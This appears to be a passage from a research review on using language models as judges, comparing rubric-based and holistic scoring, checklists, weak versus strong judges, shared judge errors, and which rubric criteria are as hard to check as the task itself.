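All five judges are older models that answer without extended reasoning. Dev and colleagues left reasoning models out because they cost more, take longer and give less reproducible results. A model that reasons at length may work through the items of a single rubric without being told to, which would shrink any advantage of separate calls. But it may also apply separate criteria more carefully. The RAND results can't show which effect is larger.

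### Where checklists have helped

Several studies report better results from checklists. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions and tested 12 judge models. The scores correlated strongly with human ratings, and average agreement between the judges rose by 0.45. The correlation is better evidence of accuracy than the agreement, since judges can agree on a wrong score.

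Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024), in *TICKing All the Boxes*, had a language model write a yes-or-no checklist for each instruction. Their method, TICK, raised exact agreement with human preferences from 46.4%, when a model scored the output directly, to 52.2%. The checklist splits the judgment and also adds information about what the instruction requires, so either could explain the 5.8-point gain.

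The largest reported gain is on legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, which draws criteria from an expert's reference answer and measures precision and recall separately. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with expert judgments, compared with 0.35 for a model that gave a single score. This fits the ASQA results well, because DeCE has a list of what the answer should contain and scores precision and recall separately, whereas Zhang's two-way judge had to merge them into one label.

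*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of generating checklists and tests using them for every question or only for some. Selective use tended to help when the judge chose between two responses, but helped less consistently when it scored one response at a time. Some checklist items that correlated poorly with human scores still resembled criteria that people had written. A low correlation may therefore mean that the human raters applied their own criteria inconsistently, rather than that the item was bad.

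### Marking student work

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested every combination of rubric detail and marking method to separate their effects. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked psychology assignments from three UK universities. The prompt contained no rubric, a condensed one or the university's full rubric. With each of these, the model either marked directly, considered the work criterion by criterion before giving one mark, or chose a degree class and then a mark within it. The researchers also varied what the prompt said about the usual distribution of grades, making 27 prompts in all.

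On the 146 assignments used for this comparison, the best method depended on the model. Gemini's error was lower when it marked criterion by criterion. Claude did best when it chose the degree class first. GPT-5.4 performed about the same with each method, and the differences were not statistically significant. The full rubric didn't improve accuracy for any model, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100.

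Even these preferences may not be stable. Corsi and colleagues ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero. With only 27 to 87 assignments per university, much of the variation could be noise. Someone who tested one model at one university could have concluded that marking each criterion separately helps, hurts or makes no difference.

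The models bunched their marks together whichever method they used. On a separate set of 608 assignments, with the best prompt for each model, two pieces of work that human graders put 10 marks apart were only about 3 marks apart in the models' grades. GPT-5.4 and Gemini marked criterion by criterion in this test but still overrated weak work and underrated strong work. They considered all the criteria in one call and chose the final mark themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate calls and a formula for the final mark would have spread the marks out.

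The kind of work being marked seems to matter more than the marking method. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models on three kinds of physics work and compared the models' rankings with those of human markers. The rank correlation was above 0.6 on structured questions, above 0.83 on scientific plots made with code, and near zero on essays, where neither marking guidance nor example essays with marks improved it. The study did not compare judging by separate criteria with holistic judging.

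Many of the structured questions are worth only one or two marks, so marking one is already close to a single check. An essay mark depends on qualities that can't be judged from any single passage. Judges do well where the question is narrow, which is roughly what proponents of rubrics would predict. But dividing an essay mark into narrow questions might not make it equally reliable, because the answers would still have to together capture what the markers mean by a good essay. The human marks may also be too inconsistent for any judge to match closely.

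The models marked the structured questions better when they were given an official solution. A false solution made their marks less accurate, although they still ranked the answers about as well. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference they receive. This is a serious weakness for rubric-based oversight, because a judge that relies on the criterion's wording will also repeat the rubric writer's mistakes.

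### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference between these results comes from how the correct labels were produced. The ASQA labels are based on counts of omissions and the biology scores on counts of items, so a judge that lists the right items is doing what the labels measure. The essay and psychology marks are overall judgments by experts, who may weigh the same criteria differently from one piece of work to the next. When a judge that scores criteria separately disagrees with these marks, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the experts noticed something outside the rubric or were inconsistent.

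The studies also split different things. TICK divides the instruction and DeCE divides a reference answer, so both give the judge specific things to look for in a particular response. RAND's decomposition divides a description of quality into narrower ones, so the judge rates an essay's structure, evidence and language separately instead of rating the whole essay. Each of these ratings is still a judgment of degree, so there is little reason to expect them to be much easier than the original question.

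The holistic prompt used for comparison may also affect the result. TICK and *CheckEval* compare checklists with scores or ratings, while in the studies by Zhang and by Dev and colleagues, the holistic judge also gets a written rubric. Decomposition looks better in the first pair of studies and mixed or worse in the second. This pattern would make sense if part of decomposition's usual advantage came from the added detail, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

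A cleaner test would give every judge the same criteria in the same words. It would independently vary whether the judge sees the criteria together or in separate calls, and whether the judge or a formula produces the final score. People who had not used those criteria would supply the correct labels. Corsi and colleagues come closest in prompt design because they vary detail and method independently, but their models always produce the final mark. RAND's item-by-item test uses separate calls and a formula, but it changes both at once and compares the results with scores that experts built from the same items.

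## Does a rubric let a weaker judge do a stronger judge's work?

Separate criteria can help a judge without making it a match for a better one. To find out whether a rubric closes the distance, researchers need four results: the accuracy of a strong judge, S, and a weak judge, W, when they judge whole outputs, and the accuracy of both judges' final verdicts when they work through separate checks. The strong judge's lead is then:

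lead on whole outputs = S(whole) − W(whole)

lead with checks = S(checks) − W(checks)

If the argument for rubrics is right, the strong judge's lead over the weak judge should be smaller when both use a rubric. Suppose that without a rubric, the strong judge is right about 90% of whole outputs and the weak judge about 70%. If they score 92% and 89% with a rubric, the lead falls from 20 points to 3, and the weak judge with a rubric does nearly as well as the strong judge without one.

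Many papers report only W(checks), showing that a small judge does tolerably well with a rubric. This result matters to anyone paying for the judging, but the small judge might have done as well without the rubric, or a strong judge might have gained more from it. The strong judge's lead can also shrink for reasons unrelated to easier checks. The strong judge may get worse, or both judges may approach the highest score that noisy labels allow.

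Zhang's experiment with reference answers has all four results, and they are mixed. On the ASQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini Flash Lite by 15.2 points with the holistic prompt. The lead fell to 10.7 points when both models split the reference answer into claims, and rose to 22.8 when both split the candidate answer. Even the smaller lead is hard to interpret, because Flash Lite made twice as many mistakes as Opus with the holistic prompt but five times as many with the reference split, where Opus made almost none. The RAND tests by Dev and colleagues are also mixed. Their results on the biology questions weakly suggest that item lists may help small models, but their results on the harmful requests show the opposite pattern.

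### Small judges with a large model's checklist

*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges with as few as half a billion parameters. GPT-4o writes five to ten yes-or-no questions for each user query, and the small judge answers each question in a separate call. The score for each question is the judge's probability of "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities of "yes" and "no", so an unsure judge gives about half a point instead of committing to an answer that may be wrong. The response's overall score is the average of its question scores.

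The researchers converted each judge's scores for two responses into a preference or a tie, then counted how often this matched the human verdict on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. Random choice would match a third of the time, and human raters matched each other 64.7% of the time. The number in most of the models' names is their size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Writes an analysis, then a score | Answers six general questions | Answers GPT-4o's checklist |
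|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.9% | 40.8% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 60.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen2-72B | 63.6% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | not reported | not reported |

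Checklists shrink the lead of the better small judges. Mistral-Nemo was 26.7 points ahead of Qwen2.5-1.5B when both scored responses directly, but only 2.5 points ahead when both had the checklist. Llama-3.2-1B is an exception because it hardly improved. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the large judges agree with people when given checklists. Llama-3-8B with a checklist did about as well as Qwen2-72B without one, but the results don't show whether Qwen2-72B would pull ahead again with a checklist too.

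Part of the improvement may come from the scoring format. Some of the smallest judges did worse than random choice when they gave a score from 1 to 10, which could happen if they often gave both responses the same number. Averaging several probabilities rarely produces a tie.

The six general questions cover qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. They split the judgment without adding anything about the particular query. That helped the smallest judges but lowered agreement for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's checklist did far better than the general questions for every judge in the table except Llama-3.2-1B, so the content of the questions seems to matter more than the splitting. One sample query is for the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, and one of its checklist items is whether the response includes the answer "Jan 9 2025", which a judge can check without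 counting any days. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the checklist questions as "a distillation of knowledge from powerful LLMs".

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. On WildBench, where the judge normally writes an analysis before scoring, they replaced each judge's analysis with GPT-4o's and let the judge choose only the score. They measured how often each judge agreed with a third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen2-1.5B's agreement rose from 36.4% to 58.2%, while Qwen2-72B's rose only from 62.3% to 62.9%, so the larger model's lead fell from 25.9 points to 4.7. GPT-4o itself agreed with Claude 60.7% of the time, so Qwen2-1.5B came close to GPT-4o's level by reading what GPT-4o had already concluded.

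The same small judge was inconsistent when it decided on its own. When the researchers sampled its answer to each WildBench checklist question three times, the answers conflicted on more than half of the questions. These checks were not easy for the small judge, though a larger judge answers them consistently.

Wei and colleagues' claim that Gemma-2-2B is comparable to GPT-4o rests on rankings of models. With the checklists, Gemma's ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.965 with a ranking based on human votes, and GPT-4o's correlated at 0.979. Each model's place in the ranking depends on its average over about a thousand queries, so many mistakes about single responses cancel out. On individual pairs, Gemma trailed GPT-4o by almost 9 points. A developer who wants to rank models can accept that gap, especially as grading WildBench 1,000 times would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o and about $28 with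 Gemma, including $3 for writing the checklists. The averaging doesn't help a firm decide whether to trust a single loan memo.

MT-Bench is also a poor place to test whether a rubric closes the gap between weak and strong judges, because the gap there is small to begin with. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges compared pairs of responses. Their agreement with the labels, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder, it ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. If a rubric let a weak judge catch up on JudgeBench, that would be far stronger evidence that rubrics can close the gap.

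### How much a single check depends on the judge

If checking a single criterion were easy for any judge, the judge's size would hardly matter. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four sizes of Qwen3 one response and one criterion at a time. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct and obtained the Qwen3 models' verdicts in several ways. The simplest was to have the model write its verdict, and another was to use a small classifier (a probe) to predict the verdict from the model's internal state. The figures are weighted accuracy for general questions and macro-F1 for science questions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises met and unmet criteria, and a perfect score is 1.

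| Judge | General, written verdict | General, probe | Science, written verdict | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.370 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.518 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.864 |

The accuracy of written verdicts depends heavily on model size. The smallest model's accuracy of 0.370 is worse than flipping a coin, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. But on the science questions, even the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.609.

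With probes, the small models perform much closer to the large ones, so they apparently contain more of the relevant information than their answers show. When Xie and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to train another model, that model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.594, and those verdicts took 10.7 times as long to produce. But the researchers trained each probe on GPT-4o's verdicts, so the method can help with oversight only while there is a stronger judge whose verdicts are worth copying. GPT-4o's verdicts were reasonably good, since people agreed with them on 90.9% by weight in an audit of 600 decisions, and the disagreements were mostly about soft qualities such as completeness and clarity.

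Xie and colleagues did not include a holistic condition. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, come closer to the test set out above. They tested Qwen judges of several sizes with four levels of guidance: no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria that many queries share, and criteria written by physicians for the specific query. Judges were consistently most accurate at preferring good responses to bad ones when they used the query-specific criteria. The general criteria often produced ties because judges marked both responses as meeting them.

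The bad responses in this test were easy to spot, however. Dhole and Agichtein made them by having a model answer each query while following the rubrics of unrelated queries. A response about one patient's fever that follows criteria for another patient's back pain will fail most of the criteria specific to the fever, and a judge needs little medical skill to see it. Responses that address the right problem but get a detail of the treatment wrong are more common and harder to judge.

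Dhole and Agichtein's queries and criteria come from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Its standard grader, GPT-4.1, decides each criterion in a separate call, and the benchmark includes physicians' verdicts for testing graders. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which grades Google's AI Overviews the same way, repeated OpenAI's test of the grader against those verdicts on 3,000 responses and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost exactly the 0.709 that OpenAI reported.

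That is far from perfect, but physicians also disagree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently judge whether a response met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. A judge that copied one of these physicians exactly would still be marked wrong about a quarter of the time if the other supplied the labels. With labels like these, a strong judge has little room to outscore a weaker one, whether or not the checks are easy.

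### When better judges repeat the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the fullest comparison with current models. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a very cheap classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. They compared both with three fast, low-priced language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged the same 5,003 output-criterion pairs, and they compared the verdicts with human labels. The outputs form nine panels. Two panels, of chemistry answers and HealthBench replies, have yes-or-no criteria. The other seven cover learners' essays, chatbot dialogue and answers to everyday questions, and mostly ask for ratings on a scale.

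Jev was compared with three language models on each of nine panels, for 27 comparisons in total. It was significantly more accurate in four, significantly less accurate in four, and within five points in another eight. The other 11 were inconclusive. Three of the four comparisons in which Jev was more accurate were on yes-or-no panels, and all four in which it was less accurate were on rating panels. Proponents of rubrics would expect roughly this pattern, since a concrete yes-or-no criterion leaves a judge less to work out than a rating from 1 to 5. Jev's verdicts on all nine panels cost about 6 cents, and Gemini's cost about $20.

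The researchers then showed the language-model judges the whole rubric at once, asked for more reasoning, and replaced each model with a more expensive one from the same company.

| Language-model judges | Jev significantly ahead | Jev significantly behind | Verdicts that repeat Jev's most confident errors | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time | 4 | 4 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
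| Whole rubric | 4 | 3 | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| More reasoning | 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| More expensive models | 2 | 4 | 94.8% | 52.0% |

For the last two columns, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each rating panel, 84 in all. Three language models judged each one, and 242 of the 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate is as high as 50.3% because judges often share a general tendency, such as strictness, that would produce some matching errors anyway. The researchers estimated this rate by counting how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other outputs with the same criterion and correct label.

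The most confident errors are an extreme selection. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six panels and by 9 on the essays. The pattern is weaker in the Decider's most confident errors. The fast models repeated 86.5% of them and the more expensive models 79.8%, compared with about 48% expected under independence for each group.

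Showing the whole rubric at once changed little except the price. Luna and Gemini cost about 1.8 times as much when they judged one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch never asked a model for a single verdict on the output, so their results cannot show whether the stronger models' lead is smaller with checks than without them. The more expensive models are also an imperfect stand-in for stronger judges. The ones from Google and DeepSeek are older than the fast models they replaced in the study, and the researchers tested no company's flagship.

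A weak judge that makes the same mistakes as a strong one looks like a good substitute, because little is lost by switching. Whether that supports the argument for rubrics depends on why the judges make the same mistakes. On the rating panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on outputs that the raters disagreed about. Many of these "errors" may be the minority side of a reasonable dispute, or a sign that the criterion is unclear. A more capable judge could not fix either problem, but a better-written criterion might.

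For the learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch suspect another cause, which is that the human raters followed conventions that the criteria never state. The raters put 36.3% of the essay ratings in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any of the fast language models put more than 4.2% there. Yet the Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model that read the same criteria, matched the human label 51.0% of the time in its best setting, about as often as the raters matched each other. Gemini matched it 29.8% of the time. The researchers can't explain this result, but it shows that a model could predict the labels this well, and that the other judges' general ability didn't give them whatever the Decider had learned about the labels.

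If unclear criteria and noisy labels cause most of the errors, a strong judge will have only a small lead on separate checks, however hard the underlying task is, because the test gives it no chance to use its greater ability. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the comparison on criteria where experts agree unanimously. Some of the shared errors would remain, because a few of Jev's confident mistakes were on outputs where all the raters agreed. Those errors may come from shared training data, which would be more worrying for oversight because the stronger judge would then miss the same problems as the weaker one.

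A developer can combine the judges in a cascade, where the cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive judge. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed such cascades with the recorded verdicts. A cascade that started with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine panels. But even with the most favourable confidence thresholds, no cascade from Jev to a fast model beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The cheap judge never passes on its confident errors, and the expensive judge would have repeated nearly all of them.

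### Verdicts without reading the output

A judge can also score well for reasons unrelated to the output. On one panel of assistant replies, Rao and Callison-Burch included a predictor that always gives the same verdict. It was right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three fast language models. On a panel of answers to everyday questions, another predictor was given only the answer's source, either ChatGPT or a Reddit user. It was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge was significantly more accurate.

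Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that always gives the same verdict. If responses meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. However, a judge can still get a high macro-F1 by guessing from the wording of each criterion. Suppose 95 of 100 responses meet an easy criterion and only 10 meet a difficult one. A judge that always passes the easy criterion and always fails the difficult one is right 92.5% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.92, without reading any responses. It misses all five failures on the easy criterion and gives every response the same total, so it cannot tell the best from the worst.

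In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of signal in HealthBench and in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge other models' responses, then trained a classifier to predict the small model's verdicts from the criterion's text alone. Adjusted for the imbalance between passes and failures, the classifier's scores were above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8.

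By itself, this proves little about the judge. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and responses will fail a criterion that requires an exact dose more often than one that requires a polite tone. A classifier could learn this pattern even from a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote two responses for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of the pairs. In the second test, they kept the response the same and reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another.

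These results are very poor, but the test material may be partly responsible. Mistral-7B wrote the contrasting responses and criteria, and a model of that size will not always produce a clean contrast, although the researchers checked for quality. They also argue that the model's capacity does not explain the findings, but they tested only one judge, a small model from 2024. A current judge might pass easily. The method is still right for any judge meant to replace a stronger one, because it tests whether the verdict depends on the output, which average accuracy over a mixed set of criteria cannot establish.

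### When nobody can write the answer into the rubric

To be useful for oversight, rubrics must work on outputs that the judge could not have produced. The smallest judges in *RocketEval* very probably judged such outputs, but GPT-4o had already worked out what a good answer should contain. Physicians did the same for the judges in Dhole and Agichtein's test. Most of the essays, chemistry answers and short dialogues in Rao and Callison-Burch's panels are well within the ability of current models, so those results are about judging fairly easy material cheaply.

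None of these experiments removes the stronger party's help. A test without that help would need problems whose solutions the researchers know but hide from both the judge and the rubric writer. A person or model no more capable than the judge would write the criteria, and a stronger model would write the outputs, some of them wrong in ways only an expert would notice. The researchers could then measure all four accuracies against the hidden solutions.

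## Which criteria are as hard to check as the original task?

How much help a judge needs from an expert or a stronger model depends on what the judge must do to check the criterion. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and blood results, then writes a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A rubric for this output could contain the six criteria below.

| What the check requires | Example | What the judge needs |
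|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated item | The plan gives a date for a follow-up appointment | The ability to read |
| Matching a supplied answer | The diagnosis is iron-deficiency anaemia | The ability to recognise that answer in other words |
| Applying expert knowledge | The plan investigates the likeliest causes of the anaemia | Medical knowledge |
| Redoing a calculation or derivation | The dose is right for the patient's weight | The data, the method and the skill to use it |
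| Confirming an absence | The plan contains no errors | A search of the whole plan, and the ability to recognise any error |
| Restating the task | The diagnosis is correct | The ability to diagnose the patient |

Each criterion is one short sentence with a yes-or-no verdict, but some are harder to check than others. Looking for a date takes no medical training, but a judge that has only the notes must diagnose the patient to decide whether the diagnosis is correct. The number and length of a rubric's criteria are therefore a poor guide to how much easier it makes judging.

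Some criteria also look easy to check but depend on a hard question. An example criterion from Pan and colleagues requires a particular error message if the response cannot answer the user's query. Finding the message is easy, but the judge must first decide whether the query can be answered.

### Finding, matching and calculating

Language models are good at finding details stated in a text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested how well models extract details from 101 Polish cases about public contracts, such as when a company filed its appeal and what fee it paid. GPT-4o was right on 97.7% of the yes-or-no details and 97.0% of the others. Some of the details were easy to guess. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late.

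Accuracy was a little lower when the model had to work out the answer. GPT-4o identified the fee a company had paid in 98.0% of cases, and the fee it should have paid, which depends on a regulation included in the prompt, in 94.1%. The difference is only about four cases. For the filing deadline, Karp and colleagues had the model extract the start date and the time allowed, then used ordinary code to calculate the deadline. A developer could handle the refinancing memo's break-even calculation the same way.

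Code can't do the checking when there is no known formula. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers it had written to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, it chose correctly 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A criterion such as "the answer is correct" would leave GPT-4o with the same problem.

Matching an answer to a reference is much easier. When Zhang showed judges a candidate answer that was an exact copy of the reference, they accepted it 94–100% of the time with every prompt design. An exact copy is the simplest possible match, and a paraphrase or a partial answer needs more judgment.

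### The work that the rubric's author does

If the patient has iron-deficiency anaemia, the criteria "the diagnosis is correct" and "the diagnosis is iron-deficiency anaemia" should get the same verdict on every response. As with the refinancing memo, naming the answer makes the check easy because the rubric's author has already worked it out, but the judge then repeats any mistake the author made.

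Who writes the criteria can matter a lot, even when the criteria contain no answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria from several sources on RubricBench, a set of response pairs whose surface features often mislead judges. With no rubric, the open model GPT-OSS-120B chose the better response 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 59.0% when it wrote its own criteria first, and to 83.1% when it used criteria written by people.

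In one of these tasks, a user asks for a polished version of a personal statement for graduate school. One response lists suggestions and the other contains the rewritten statement. A human author wrote the criterion "returns a revised self-introduction, not an analysis". Any judge can check that at a glance, but the author had the difficult task of noticing that this was the difference that mattered.

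Sun and colleagues also learned a bank of criteria from about 36,600 pairs of responses labeled with human preferences. With six criteria from the bank for each task, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8%. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 55.3% without a rubric to 77.4%, well above GPT-5.4's 61.1% without one. Good criteria can evidently make a weak judge much more useful, but the knowledge behind these criteria came from thousands of human preferences.

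### Presence and absence

A claim that something is absent is true only if every passage lacks it, so a judge has to check the whole plan to confirm that it contains no errors. One passage is enough to confirm that something is present, such as a follow-up date.

The effort a check takes also depends on the verdict. A judge has to search the whole output to reject the claim that it contains a date, because the date could be anywhere, but has to find only one error to reject the claim that it contains none. A person can therefore audit "yes, there is a date" or "no, there is an error" by reading the passage the judge cites. To audit "no errors", the person has to repeat the search.

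A single criterion that requires something to be absent, such as incorrect statements, works like a rubric in which every criterion must pass. If a treatment plan makes 60 statements and a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, the judge will pass a fully correct plan only about 30% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. A more lenient judge would wrongly flag fewer statements but miss more real errors. Wording the criterion positively doesn't remove the problem, since "every sentence is in the future tense" means that no sentence is in any other tense.

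A criterion that requires something to be absent is easier to check when it specifies what to look for. For example, a text search can nearly settle whether a response meets the criterion "The plan does not prescribe ibuprofen." "Contains no errors" gives the judge nothing specific to search for, so the judge has to recognise anything that could be wrong with any statement.

Omissions are harder still to check, because the judge needs an idea of what the output should contain and can't get it by reading the output more carefully. The reference answers in Zhang's experiment provided that idea, so the judge could check that nothing was missing by looking for a few specific items.

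### Criteria on which judges disagree

Pan and colleagues' RubricEval shows how judges do on single criteria that are hard to decide. The researchers began with 20,685 criteria from existing tests of how well models follow instructions. People had written or verified all of them, and nine open models wrote the responses. The researchers then selected and labelled the cases in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 judged each response on its full list of criteria at once. The researchers discarded every case on which all four agreed.
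2. The same four models judged the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 cases form the Easy subset.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons in the cases that were still disputed. The 1,452 cases on which these two agreed form the Hard subset, and the researchers discarded the rest.

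Even the Easy cases began as disagreements, so these results understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not reported | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 79.9% |
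| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not reported | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | not reported |

Pan and colleagues' labeling method affects several of these scores. The strongest judge, o3, helped set the Hard labels, but Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well and had no part in setting them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are at a disadvantage because they were among the four original judges, and the Hard subset contains only cases where those four disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong every time. GPT-4o was not one of the four, so its 56.0% is better evidence that the cases are hard to judge.

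The labels also limit how high a judge can score. The researchers' procedure matched the human verdict on 85.4% of the disputed cases that people had labelled. A judge that always agreed with people might score only about 85% on the Hard subset, and o3 and Gemini 3 Pro are already close to that. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and this benchmark may not show how much better newer judges are.

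Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of these types, over both subsets.

| Type and example | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: gives a length of stay for each destination | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Exclusion: never uses the letter "e" | 80.4 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
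| Order: lists items from oldest to newest | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Quality: each sentence has a clear meaning | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Task completion: replaces every instance of a phrase | 73.5 | 86.6 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Role: writes as a painfully shy 11-year-old girl | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| All 13 types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

They identify quality, task completion, role, topic and format as common sources of failure. On each of these, three of the four judges did worse than their overall average, though often by only a few points. Exclusion was no harder than inclusion, which makes sense if the criteria name what to look for, as the example does. The inclusion example also covers every destination, so the judge has to search the whole itinerary for both examples.

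The results for criteria about order suggest that difficulty depends on the judge as well as the criterion. Checking whether dates run from oldest to newest is a simple procedure, and the reasoning model o3-mini got 89.3% of cases about order right, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4o. There is no comparable procedure for deciding whether a voice sounds like a shy child. All these comparisons are rough because the researchers had already removed the undisputed cases of every type. And because the benchmark tests whether responses follow instructions, it has few criteria like "the diagnosis is correct".

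Writing out reasons before each verdict raised judges' balanced accuracy from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. On Hard cases alone, Qwen's accuracy rose from 51.0%, close to guessing, to 62.8%. The GPT-4.1 result is less informative because GPT-4.1 helped produce the Easy labels by giving verdicts in the same format.

Both models also did worse when they judged all the criteria at once: with reasoning, Qwen scored 69.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 70.4%. But the benchmark includes these cases because judging all the criteria at once had produced disagreement, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of judging each criterion in a separate call.

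In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 judged the same responses, checking all the criteria at once without writing out reasons. GPT-4o scored the responses at 80% and GPT-5.1 at 55%. When three judges checked each criterion in a separate call, with reasoning, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Style and substance in a legal examination

GPT-4o was also far too generous when Karp and colleagues used it to grade legal writing. Applicants for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment on a set of facts. In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, each wrote one under the examination's time limit. The official committee marked all three judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

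In each cell below, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion and maximum mark | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Style and language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
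| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three judgments that the committee failed. The largest gap is in the use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik only repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them, but GPT-4o gave both 28 out of 30. The marks for logic are harder to compare, because GPT-4o's instructions described that criterion as whether the ruling was complete, enforceable and justified.

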